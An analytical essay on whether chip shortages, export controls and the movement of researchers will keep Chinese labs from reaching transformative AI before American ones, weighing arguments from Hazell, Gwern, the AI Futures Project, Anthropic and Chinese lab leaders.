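# Whether chip shortages and the movement of researchers would keep China from reaching transformative AI first

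## The question and the background it needs

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. American and Chinese companies are the most likely to build it, and people care which country gets there first for several reasons. China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defense and attack, as Chan (2026) told a US House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. According to Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, many in Washington believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) wins a permanent strategic advantage. Graylin thinks key parts of this view need a closer look. A more practical reason to care is that anyone who wants to influence how companies develop transformative AI needs to know who is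 likely to develop it.

That last reason is close to the one that led Julian Hazell to write the blog post *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower* (2023). Hazell was 60% confident that China was overhyped as an AI superpower, and 70% confident that the US was "much more likely" to build transformative AI before China, especially if it came within 5 to 15 years. The 70% is Hazell's confidence in a statement about likelihoods, not the probability that the US is first. A commenter pointed this out, and Hazell agreed that explicit probabilities would have been clearer. Hazell thought China's two biggest hurdles were hardware and other countries attracting its best researchers. If China came second, it might be only a year or two behind, though Hazell expected the gap to grow.

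People use the word "first" loosely in this debate. In the strict sense, a Chinese lab reaches transformative AI before any other lab. In a looser sense, it gets there so close in time to the American leader that outsiders would argue over who won. In the loosest sense, it follows the leader within months. It makes sense to date arrival from the day a lab has a system able to transform the economy, since economic statistics could take years to show the change.

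The choice of reading matters because a chip shortage could settle the strict question but leave the looser ones open. A shortage would stop a Chinese lab from being strictly first if it preserved any American lead, however small. Stopping one from following within months would mean holding the gap at a year or more, which is much harder given that Chan put the gap in April 2026 at "several months or more". Hazell's gap of a year or two is too long for a Chinese lab to count as "first" on any of these readings, so a gap of a few months would count against part of Hazell's view even if American labs stayed ahead.

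Which reading matters depends on the concern. If a lead of a few weeks is enough to win a permanent advantage, only the strict reading matters. If the concern is military use, or how carefully labs handle dangerous systems, a follower six months behind matters nearly as much as the leader.

### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. It comes from AI chips, processors built to do vast numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2022–23, cost $34,000 at release, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. A frontier project, one that aims to produce the most capable model of its day, needs tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips.

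A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a computing job in total FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which made it the largest training run known at the time. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, a fairly coarse format that trades precision for speed. At that rate, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to train Grok 4, and 100,000 of them would need about four weeks. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and because developers do some of the arithmetic in slower, more precise formats.

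Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing power. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) does this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Amazon's Trainium2, for instance, has about two-thirds of the H100's peak speed, so three Trainium2s count as about two H100e.

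The measure counts only peak arithmetic speed and omits much that affects real performance, most importantly memory. A model produces its answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. Fast arithmetic is of limited use if the memory cannot supply the parameters quickly enough. This is why AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor. The H100 and its successor, the H200, each count as one H100e. They contain the same processor die, according to the Washington think tank IFP, but the H200 runs models better because it has six stacks of more advanced memory where the H100 has five.

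H100e figures also leave out software and networking, and for Chinese chips these omissions cause errors in opposite directions. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, has much less mature software than Nvidia, so its customers get less out of each chip than the H100e figure suggests. But Huawei is good at connecting chips, and its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them at high speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Epoch AI, which reports both facts in a study of Huawei, thinks the software gap matters more for now and that Huawei's real performance is probably below its H100e figure. Comparisons of the two companies in H100e are therefore more likely to overstate Huawei's performance than to understate it.

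The gap between arithmetic and useful work can also change quickly. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of its data and analysis, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. The agent estimate accounts for memory and the links between chips. H100e remains the best common unit for adding up very different chips, but only large differences between totals, such as a factor of ten rather than 1.5, should carry much weight.

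Developers use their compute for research, training and inference, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Training is the long run that produces a model. Research here means the experiments in which staff test ideas, often at a smaller scale, to find out which are worth a large run. Inference is running the finished model for users. All three draw on the same stock of chips, so China could have enough for one training run as big as any in the US and still be short of chips for the experiments that make such a run worthwhile, or for serving the customers who pay for it.

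Epoch AI also distinguishes the compute a company uses from the compute it owns. The difference is large enough to matter for Chinese labs, since they can rent chips in data centers outside China. This is usually called remote access.

### Who makes the chips

No single company makes an AI chip from start to finish. One company designs the chip, a foundry makes the processor, and a memory maker supplies the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The processor and memory sit side by side in one package. The foundry and the memory maker both depend on suppliers of manufacturing equipment, especially lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns onto silicon.

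| Link in the chain | Main firms outside China | Main firms in China |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Nvidia; also Google, Amazon, AMD | Huawei; also Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin |
| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC; also Hua Hong |
| Memory maker | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT |
| Lithography supplier | ASML (Netherlands) | SMEE, Shanghai Yuliangsheng |

Outside China, some steps in the chip supply chain depend on very few companies. TSMC makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips, whoever designs them, and only ASML sells extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which the most advanced chips require. Epoch AI judged that high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most expensive part of the chip, was perhaps the tightest constraint on world production in late 2025.

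China has a firm for nearly every link in the chip supply chain, though not one equal to its foreign competitors. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), a paper republished by a Slovak think tank on Asia, identifies lithography equipment and memory production as the hardest bottlenecks. Foundries label each manufacturing generation, or process node, in nanometers, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. SMIC is not allowed to buy EUV machines, so to reach the smaller nodes it has to use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. Every extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error, which lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. Chan reports that SMIC has begun testing a Chinese-made DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, and that a lab in Shenzhen has built a prototype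 EUV machine that is probably years from commercial use.

The two columns of the table overlap more than they seem to. Epoch AI recounts that when analysts took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found a processor from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Because Huawei's chips can contain foreign parts, counting them doesn't measure how many chips China can make alone.

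Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself.

### The Chinese labs

Most discussion of Chinese frontier models is about six companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (the GLM models) are startups. The other three are large internet companies for which AI is one business among several. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao, and Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, makes Hunyuan.

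Several of these labs publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most top American models are closed, and customers can use them only through the developer's service or a cloud partner's.

The compute shortage affects the startups most. Chan attributes this to a lack of money as well as to export controls. Even the largest Chinese companies have much less to spend than their American rivals. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Large companies also have more ways than startups to get around a shortage at home. In January 2025 Dylan Patel, who heads the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about export controls, that ByteDance was a top customer for rented chips at Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies.

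### US export controls

Export controls are the rules by which the US and its allies restrict the sale of advanced chips, memory and chipmaking tools to China. In the US the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of them. Some predate the current AI boom. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC and kept ASML's EUV machines out of China. The main steps since then are these:

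- October 2022: BIS restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools, the biggest change in US technology-export policy toward China in decades according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them, and covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.
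- December 2024: BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs reported.
- April 2025: The Trump administration halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China, and reverses itself three months later, as Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, recounts.
- January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case licensing for sales of the more powerful H200 to China.
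- November 2026: BIS requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply "significant" compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

One large rule is absent because it never took effect. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips. In May, days before the requirement was due to start, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it, but did not formally replace it until November 2026. Meanwhile, according to Reuters, data centers multiplied in places such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power from them.

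The purpose of the controls has not been consistent. BIS described the 2022 and 2023 rules as limiting China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. The H200 decision is hard to reconcile with that aim. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington has never settled whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions under which it develops. Slowing China down might be enough to keep an American lab strictly first, but only a firm cap would be likely to keep a Chinese lab from following within months.

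## The case that China will not get there first

In February 2023, after the October 2022 export controls, Hazell argued that some of the most promising routes to transformative AI would need enormous amounts of compute, which China had a "massive problem" producing. China's proposed fixes didn't look good enough to Hazell to bring its chipmakers to the cutting edge, and the US government was also stopping China from buying the advanced chips it couldn't produce.

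The other main reason was that Chinese-born scientists who go abroad tend to return at low rates, so China would struggle if it relied on them. China might attract foreign scientists if it were more liberal and had a higher quality of life, but such a society is hard to create, and many in the Chinese government might not want it.

Hazell also gave three lesser reasons. He was 75% confident that Chinese research in the areas that mattered most was less impressive than the headlines suggested. Economic growth would probably slow, making it harder to justify spending on a huge speculative project. And success with surveillance or consumer products might not be enough to get Chinese labs to the frontier. Hazell was only 60% confident in the central judgment about chips and researchers, which included the claim that neither problem was easy to solve.

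Commenters mostly questioned the numbers. MichaelA, who found the 70% claim vague, also could not tell whether it applied only if transformative AI came within 5 to 15 years, or combined a general claim with a second one about short timelines. Robi Rahman noticed that another figure, 65%, covered three claims at once. Hazell split it into a 90% chance that China could still be important in second or third place, a 90% chance that second place might mean being only a year or two behind, and an 80% chance that the gap would grow. These multiply to about 65%, which is consistent with the original figure.

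Hazell also listed developments that would favor China. It might solve its chip problems, lead in an alternative such as quantum computing, or find that transformative AI needed less compute than people thought. It might bring many more researchers home or start attracting many from abroad. It might also avoid the slowdown in growth, spend a much larger share of its GDP on AI than other countries, or benefit from its centralized access to data. Its labs might produce leading research or follow the West closely. An important algorithm or architecture from China would be especially interesting.

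David Krueger replied that China had already produced one. Kaiming He was working at Microsoft's research lab in China when he invented ResNets in 2015. ResNets are neural networks with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, use the same shortcuts. The example is good evidence that researchers in China could do foundational work long before 2023, but weaker evidence about Chinese companies, since the lab belonged to an American company.

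Chinese labs have since followed the West closely, which was one item on Hazell's list. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, they have been only around six months behind for some time.

### The premises

Hazell's two main reasons make two separate arguments. The argument from chips has four premises:

1. Getting to transformative AI first takes a very large amount of compute, for experiments as well as for the final training run.
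2. China cannot make enough advanced chips before transformative AI arrives.
3. China cannot buy, rent or smuggle enough chips to make up the difference.
4. Chinese labs cannot overcome the shortage by using compute more efficiently, copying American models or pooling their chips.

The argument from researchers has two:

5. Getting there first takes a large share of the world's best AI researchers.
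6. China cannot assemble them, because too few of its own come home and too few foreigners come.

Both arguments also need a premise that Hazell's summary leaves unstated:

7. American labs do not slow down by more than their lead.

The argument from chips fails if any one of its premises fails. If China can rent enough compute abroad, for example, it hardly matters how far behind its chip factories are. But the argument from researchers would still hold, because China could have all the chips it wanted and still lack people who could use them well. Likewise, the argument from chips could hold even if China had the people. Anyone who accepts both arguments, as Hazell did, can therefore give up one without giving up the conclusion.

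Chip shortages and the movement of researchers are connected, because finding ways to do more with fewer chips takes good researchers. The better China's researchers are, the harder it is to argue that its labs cannot work around a shortage.

The premise about American labs came into question in 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading American labs, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes his warning that if American labs slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

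In November Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American lab paused for six weeks and China kept its pace, that lead would shrink by between an eighth and a quarter. It might shrink by less, though. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Chinese labs make part of their progress by following American ones closely, so they would have less to follow.

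### Why fewer chips would mean a lasting lag

China has a lot of chips in total, but they may be too scattered to train one very large model. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made this argument in November 2024, in *The State of Chinese AI*. Gwern thought mainland China probably had hundreds of thousands of H100s, but with a dozen in one place and a thousand in another. To train a frontier model, a single owner needs a huge number of them in one data center, connected and debugged well enough to run for three months or more. Smuggling can supply the chips but not a working cluster of that size. Elon Musk, by contrast, could fill a data center with 100,000 chips within about a year.

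Gwern argued that companies with scattered chips could only train small models or run existing ones, so they competed on price, made almost no profit, and copied what American labs had already shown to work. Lifting the export controls wouldn't change much, because the economy was weak, founders could be personally liable when a startup failed, and Gwern saw no will at Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent to gamble on enormous projects. China would always be "just 6 months behind", matching each achievement only after the leaders had moved on.

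Gwern called this an "extreme bear case", didn't hold it very strongly, and admitted to knowing no Mandarin. Gwern also proposed three tests for readers to apply later. The first was whether, after 6 months, the research result that everyone was rushing to imitate would have come from China. Arguably it did, since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* credits it with causing a reassessment of the global competition. The US stayed ahead on the other two tests, which were whether the best AI data center would be in China after 12 months and whether people would turn to a Chinese model for their hardest tasks after 18.

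The argument about scattered chips is weaker now, because Chinese companies have since rented large, well-connected data centers abroad. The part about money and demand has held up better. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, blame a "vicious cycle" of weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices. UBS analysts put the combined capital spending of China's internet leaders in 2025 at about $57 billion, roughly a tenth of their American peers', according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

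*China-AI forecasts*, an earlier forum post, reached the same conclusion from growth alone, arguing that China was unlikely to become a rich country or to challenge American labs without reforms to the rule of law. One commenter replied that the national average is misleading, since about 480 million people live in coastal provinces that are much richer than the rest. Another objected that slow growth might matter if AGI were two decades away, but not if it came in 2026. This second objection seriously limits any argument from growth, whereas a chip shortage matters most in the near term, before China has had time to build up its own production.

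*Why America Wins* (2025), by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, considers what would happen if China pooled its chips. The group estimated that the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and expected those shares to stay about the same through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones, and export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive. The US was therefore adding compute about 6.4 times as fast as China (4 × 1.6), slightly more than its fivefold advantage in existing chips.

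No single American company has all of that advantage. Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. The group therefore assumed, in China's favor, that China would gather two-thirds of its chips into one national project starting in 2026, with 10% of the world's compute. The leading American company would have 15–20% by 2026–27, only 1.5 to 2 times as much, and the group expected China to trail by three to six months through 2028.

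In December 2026, China's chips are still spread across competing companies, yet its lag is not much longer than the group predicted it would be if China pooled them. This supports the prediction that the US would stay ahead. It also suggests that a given shortage of compute delays China less than the group's reasoning implies.

China's lag might grow. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that a lab with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements to its algorithms, and that this advantage compounds as AI models do more of the research themselves.

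The paper describes two scenarios for 2028, when Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived. In one, Washington has tightened the controls, cut off China's access to chips abroad and made it harder for Chinese labs to train on the outputs of American models (distillation). American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington has done none of this or has loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic's introduction warns that China might overtake America in this second scenario, but the scenario describes Chinese models as slightly less capable. Strictly speaking, then, an American lab is first in both scenarios, and the policies determine whether a Chinese lab follows within months.

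Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. IFP argued in November 2026 that existing federal powers could double the current lead by the end of 2027. Doubling a lead of about six months would give a year, the bottom of Anthropic's range. Even people who think America is well placed don't claim a lead of many years. Lifland (2026) called the American lead "nowhere near" that long in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project.

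Anthropic also has a lot to gain from the policies it proposes. It competes with Chinese labs, and its paper recommends that Washington restrict their access to chips, stop them from copying American models and promote American AI abroad. Since then Anthropic has listed on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives have promoted the idea of a race with China, an idea that serves their companies. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) dismissed the paper, but the newspaper is owned by the Chinese state and has an interest too.

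The political scientist Jeffrey Ding made a more substantial criticism in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He noted that Amodei had predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would come in 2026–27, and accused Anthropic of moving the date back to sustain a sense of emergency. Anthropic's later prediction, that the technology will arrive *by* 2028, is compatible with the earlier one. But Ding is right that the case for the controls depends on the date. If transformative AI takes another decade, the controls have more time to backfire by pushing China to build its own chip industry.

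### What became of the argument from researchers

Later versions of the case still rely on chip shortages but mostly drop the argument about researchers. Anthropic credits Chinese labs with "world-class, innovative talent" and says that a lack of compute holds them back. The AI Futures Project compared China's larger population and greater number of science and engineering PhDs with America's ability to recruit from the whole world, and wasn't sure which country had the advantage. The success of DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, probably has a lot to do with this change, because it made the rest of the world reassess the competition and made it hard to argue that China lacks good researchers.

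The AI Futures Project granted that China might have more talent, but gave three reasons why this wouldn't make up for having fewer chips. First, algorithmic ideas leak quickly between companies and countries, so neither side can get far ahead on them. Second, if there is a gap in algorithms, the US is probably ahead. Third, researchers need compute to test their ideas, so extra researchers add less than one might expect.

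The group modeled a future in which AI systems as good as the best human researchers expand the research workforce 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed. In that model, progress becomes only 25 times faster. The group concluded that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers" by comparison.

That conclusion is too strong, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers. For 1,000 times as many researchers to give 25 times the speed, the exponent has to be about 0.47. Two to four times as many researchers would then make progress 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. If compute has the remaining exponent of 0.53, having a fifth as much of it cuts the speed to about 42%, and the extra researchers bring China back up to only 60–80% of the American pace. This calculation is much cruder than the group's own model, but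 it suggests that talent could make up for a good part of a chip shortage, but not all of it.

In December 2026, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, partly revived the argument that the movement of researchers would hold China back. Qian notes that most Chinese-born researchers at American institutions have stayed there, and that Chinese labs have trouble luring them back. Chinese labs pay about an eighth of what American labs do, and a shortage of compute leaves their researchers less free to try new ideas. An investor in Shanghai told Hindustan Times that without chips, China's top engineers might change jobs or leave the country.

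In this version, the talent argument no longer supports the case independently of the chip argument. If researchers stay away because China lacks chips, then more chips would bring some of them back and weaken both arguments. Qian doesn't give talent much weight anyway, and thinks that even a real American brain drain would happen too slowly to change who leads in the near term.

### Chinese researchers who agree

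Some of the strongest support comes from people running Chinese labs, who spoke at a summit in Beijing in January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translated the discussion. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), said that the gap with the US "might still be widening". Tang thought that China's lead in open-weight models made the gap look smaller than it was, because that comparison left out closed American models. Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American compute might be 10 to 100 times as large as China's. Lin added that American labs put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its own to meet delivery commitments. Anthropic described the same disadvantage in research four months later.

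Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, was more optimistic and thought the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in three to five years was "actually quite high". One condition was a breakthrough in lithography, but Yao worried more that too few people in China take risky bets. Chinese teams quickly reproduce what others have proved possible, but they are reluctant to work on problems such as continual learning (models that keep learning after training), where nobody knows what will work. Gwern had made much the same complaint. This argument about researchers differs from Hazell's because bringing more of them home wouldn't fix the problem.

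These speakers had reasons to sound either pessimistic or optimistic. Complaining about a shortage can help a lab get more state support, and Tang said the government could help improve conditions. But Z.ai had listed its shares in Hong Kong that same month, which gave its founder good reason to sound confident.

Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence now expect the American lead to widen in 2027, after Chinese developers narrowed the performance gap to as little as 3% in September, according to The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen*. Since the November rule on rented compute, Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Tencent's president has told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down. Tang sounded more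 confident in June, before the rule. When Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

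## The case that shortages will not decide it, and the case that China has other aims

Some people who reject the argument from chips think that China will work around the shortage or outlast it, so a Chinese lab could still be first. Others agree that China will probably come second, but think this is less because of the shortage than because building transformative AI isn't China's main aim.

### The catch-up view

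In 2024 the American physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu talked to scientists, investors and technologists in Beijing and reported "quiet confidence" among them that nothing the US did would stop China's rise. They expected China to manage the AI training it needed, and although they thought a Chinese EUV machine might take some years, they weren't really worried. Hsu thought the Biden administration had designed the chip controls on the assumption that AGI was very close, so that even a short delay would leave China permanently behind.

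There is a decent argument behind this confidence, though confidence is weak evidence by itself. Export controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won in open competition. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, according to Chan, and by 2025 Chinese chips had 41%. The controls have also pushed Chinese labs to work with Huawei and Cambricon on making chips and software work together, which has been a weakness of Chinese chips. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, said in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) that Chinese chipmakers now have the whole home market to themselves. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If that works, it will show that a Chinese lab can train a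 large model mainly on domestic hardware.

Chan thinks the controls slow Chinese AI now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term. Whether the boost would come soon enough depends on when transformative AI arrives. Hindustan Times puts China at least ten years behind the US in making the best chips. Closing that gap in seven years instead of ten would make no difference if the contest ended in 2029.

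Jensen Huang has repeatedly argued that the US would benefit from letting Nvidia sell more chips in China, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. He has an obvious interest in those sales, since he returned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after a short absence, according to NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026). *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on trusting Nvidia. It argues that controls cost American and allied chip companies a lot of revenue, which leaves them less to spend on research.

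This would be more convincing if those companies had chips to spare. CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, reports in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that when uncertainty about the rules stalled Nvidia's H200 sales to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity to its newest chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered. As long as TSMC cannot meet demand, most lost Chinese sales become American ones. Huang's argument will get stronger when the shortage ends.

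Chip shortages have also made Chinese labs good at getting more out of each chip. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, says that American labs have never developed this skill because they never had to. His remarks come from The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, a translation of an unofficial recording that Liang has not confirmed. But Chinese labs publish many of their techniques, and American labs can apply them to far more chips.

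### What open models can do

Publishing also has advantages for the labs that do it. Z.ai, for instance, adopted a DeepSeek method that reduces the computing and memory a model needs to handle long texts. In an essay translated by ChinaTalk, FuneralAI, a satirical Chinese blog about the AI industry, built a theory of the competition on this kind of sharing. The essay borrows its vocabulary from Mao's 1938 lectures on the war with Japan, in which he rejected both the "theory of quick victory" and the expectation of defeat in favor of a long war.

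FuneralAI agrees with the pessimists that America has the most and best chips, that it was first to build up high-quality training data, and that once somebody has proved a method works, the rest is mostly a matter of scale. FuneralAI argues that Chinese labs would have been certain to lose if they had kept their models closed, but that open models put every AI team outside the closed American labs on the same side. After Moonshot released its K3 model in July 2026, the US government considered restricting American companies' use of open models. More than 270 companies and organizations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter defending open models, and K3 stayed legal. FuneralAI doubts that so many would have defended a closed Chinese model.

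The blog predicts that small, cheap models will eventually handle 90% of demand. FuneralAI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which runs on an ordinary gaming graphics card, already matches the best model from six months earlier.

All this is a good reason to expect Chinese labs to survive and have many users, but a much weaker reason to expect one of them to build transformative AI first. FuneralAI says that OpenAI and Anthropic keep a large lead and that K3 is a full generation behind Anthropic's Fable 5. Even if Chinese labs had the commercial success of serving 90% of demand, a lab serving the other 10% could easily be the one that builds transformative AI.

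Open models help American companies too. Graylin points out that Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and expects most Chinese advances to reach American products quickly. Giving away its best work is fine for a lab that is following others, but it is a problem for one trying to take and hold the lead, because others can easily keep up.

Tang Jie's reply to Musk in June was also a claim about catching up with an existing American model. Shen, in *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic's Fable 5?*, took Tang to mean that a Chinese match for Fable 5 could arrive before the end of 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had just ranked second to Fable 5 at coding the visible parts of websites. But Anthropic had already released Fable 5. Tang could be right about how long it takes to match an existing American model, and American labs could still make every important advance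 first.

### Electricity and engineers

China adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, according to Graylin. This would be a big advantage if electricity were what held AI companies back. CNAS reports that electricity was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but that chips became the tightest constraint in 2026.

China's own data centers show the same thing. SemiAnalysis estimates that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data-center capacity, compared with about 56 in the US by the end of 2026, as reported in World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國*. That is over 40% of the American total, far above China's share of the world's AI chips. But the figure covers all kinds of data centers, and Goldman Sachs found in July that customers were filling new Chinese data centers more slowly than expected, partly because they couldn't get chips.

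Cheap power lets China get by with worse chips. Goldman Sachs estimates that Chinese chips deliver only 10–30% as much computing per watt as imported ones, so a Chinese data center using them needs roughly three to ten times the electricity to do the same work. That is feasible in a country with power to spare, but not for an American company waiting for a grid connection. Abundant electricity therefore makes China's chips more useful, but it doesn't give China more of them. If China's chip production grew enough, or if American companies ran short of power again, this advantage would matter much more than it does today.

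China also has an abundance of engineers. Graylin says that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. According to Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang told investors that the biggest gap with the US was in resources, not talent or technology. In the unconfirmed transcript, Liang adds that shortages of skilled people rarely last more than two or three years, because so many people train for the jobs. That is plausible for engineers who can run and adapt models, but less obviously true of the few researchers who come up with new methods. Liang was also asking the investors for money, so he had a reason to describe the problem as one that money could fix.

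The catch-up view looked stronger before the November rule on rented compute. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, described the mood among Chinese developers as "worried" but not yet depressed. An essay he had posted about the "darkest hour" of China's AI models circulated widely in the industry before it disappeared from the internet.

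### The view that China is running a different race

Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and government services, much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that AGI is not their goal. The 2017 national AI plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative both focused on these uses. The latest five-year plan prioritizes "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, where China's factories and supply chains are a strength. Robots are also a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

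Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that China's strategy prioritizes long-term development while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence.

Graylin compares the situation to the stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch hares alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Graylin thinks the US is chasing the stag, superintelligence, while China collects hares by using "good enough" AI throughout its economy. The comparison fits the problem of making superintelligence safe, which might well take cooperation, but not the problem of building it, since an American lab does not need China's help to do that.

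The main problem with this view is that it compares a government with companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh's headline contrasts China with American companies, and Chan's strongest statement is about policymakers. But companies build frontier models in both countries. Graylin himself insists that Chinese labs are fierce commercial rivals, that they released open models for business reasons and not on state orders, and that the Chinese government knew little about DeepSeek's work before January 2025. If he is right, the government's preference for factories and hospitals is weak evidence of what the labs are trying to do.

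Some of the labs want AGI. Chan names two major exceptions to the general pattern, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make two of China's best-known families of models. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that Liang told investors AGI comes before profit. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which analyzes leaked minutes of the same meeting, says that Liang calls AGI the "main quest" and neglected DeepSeek's consumer products so badly that the company considered closing them. In the circulated transcript, Liang describes DeepSeek's plan, which American labs share, to reach AGI fastest by having each model help build the next one.

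Even so, Liang seems to expect America to stay ahead in capability for now, while China becomes the low-cost producer, as it did in many other industries. ChinaTalk wrote that he didn't sound like someone racing against time.

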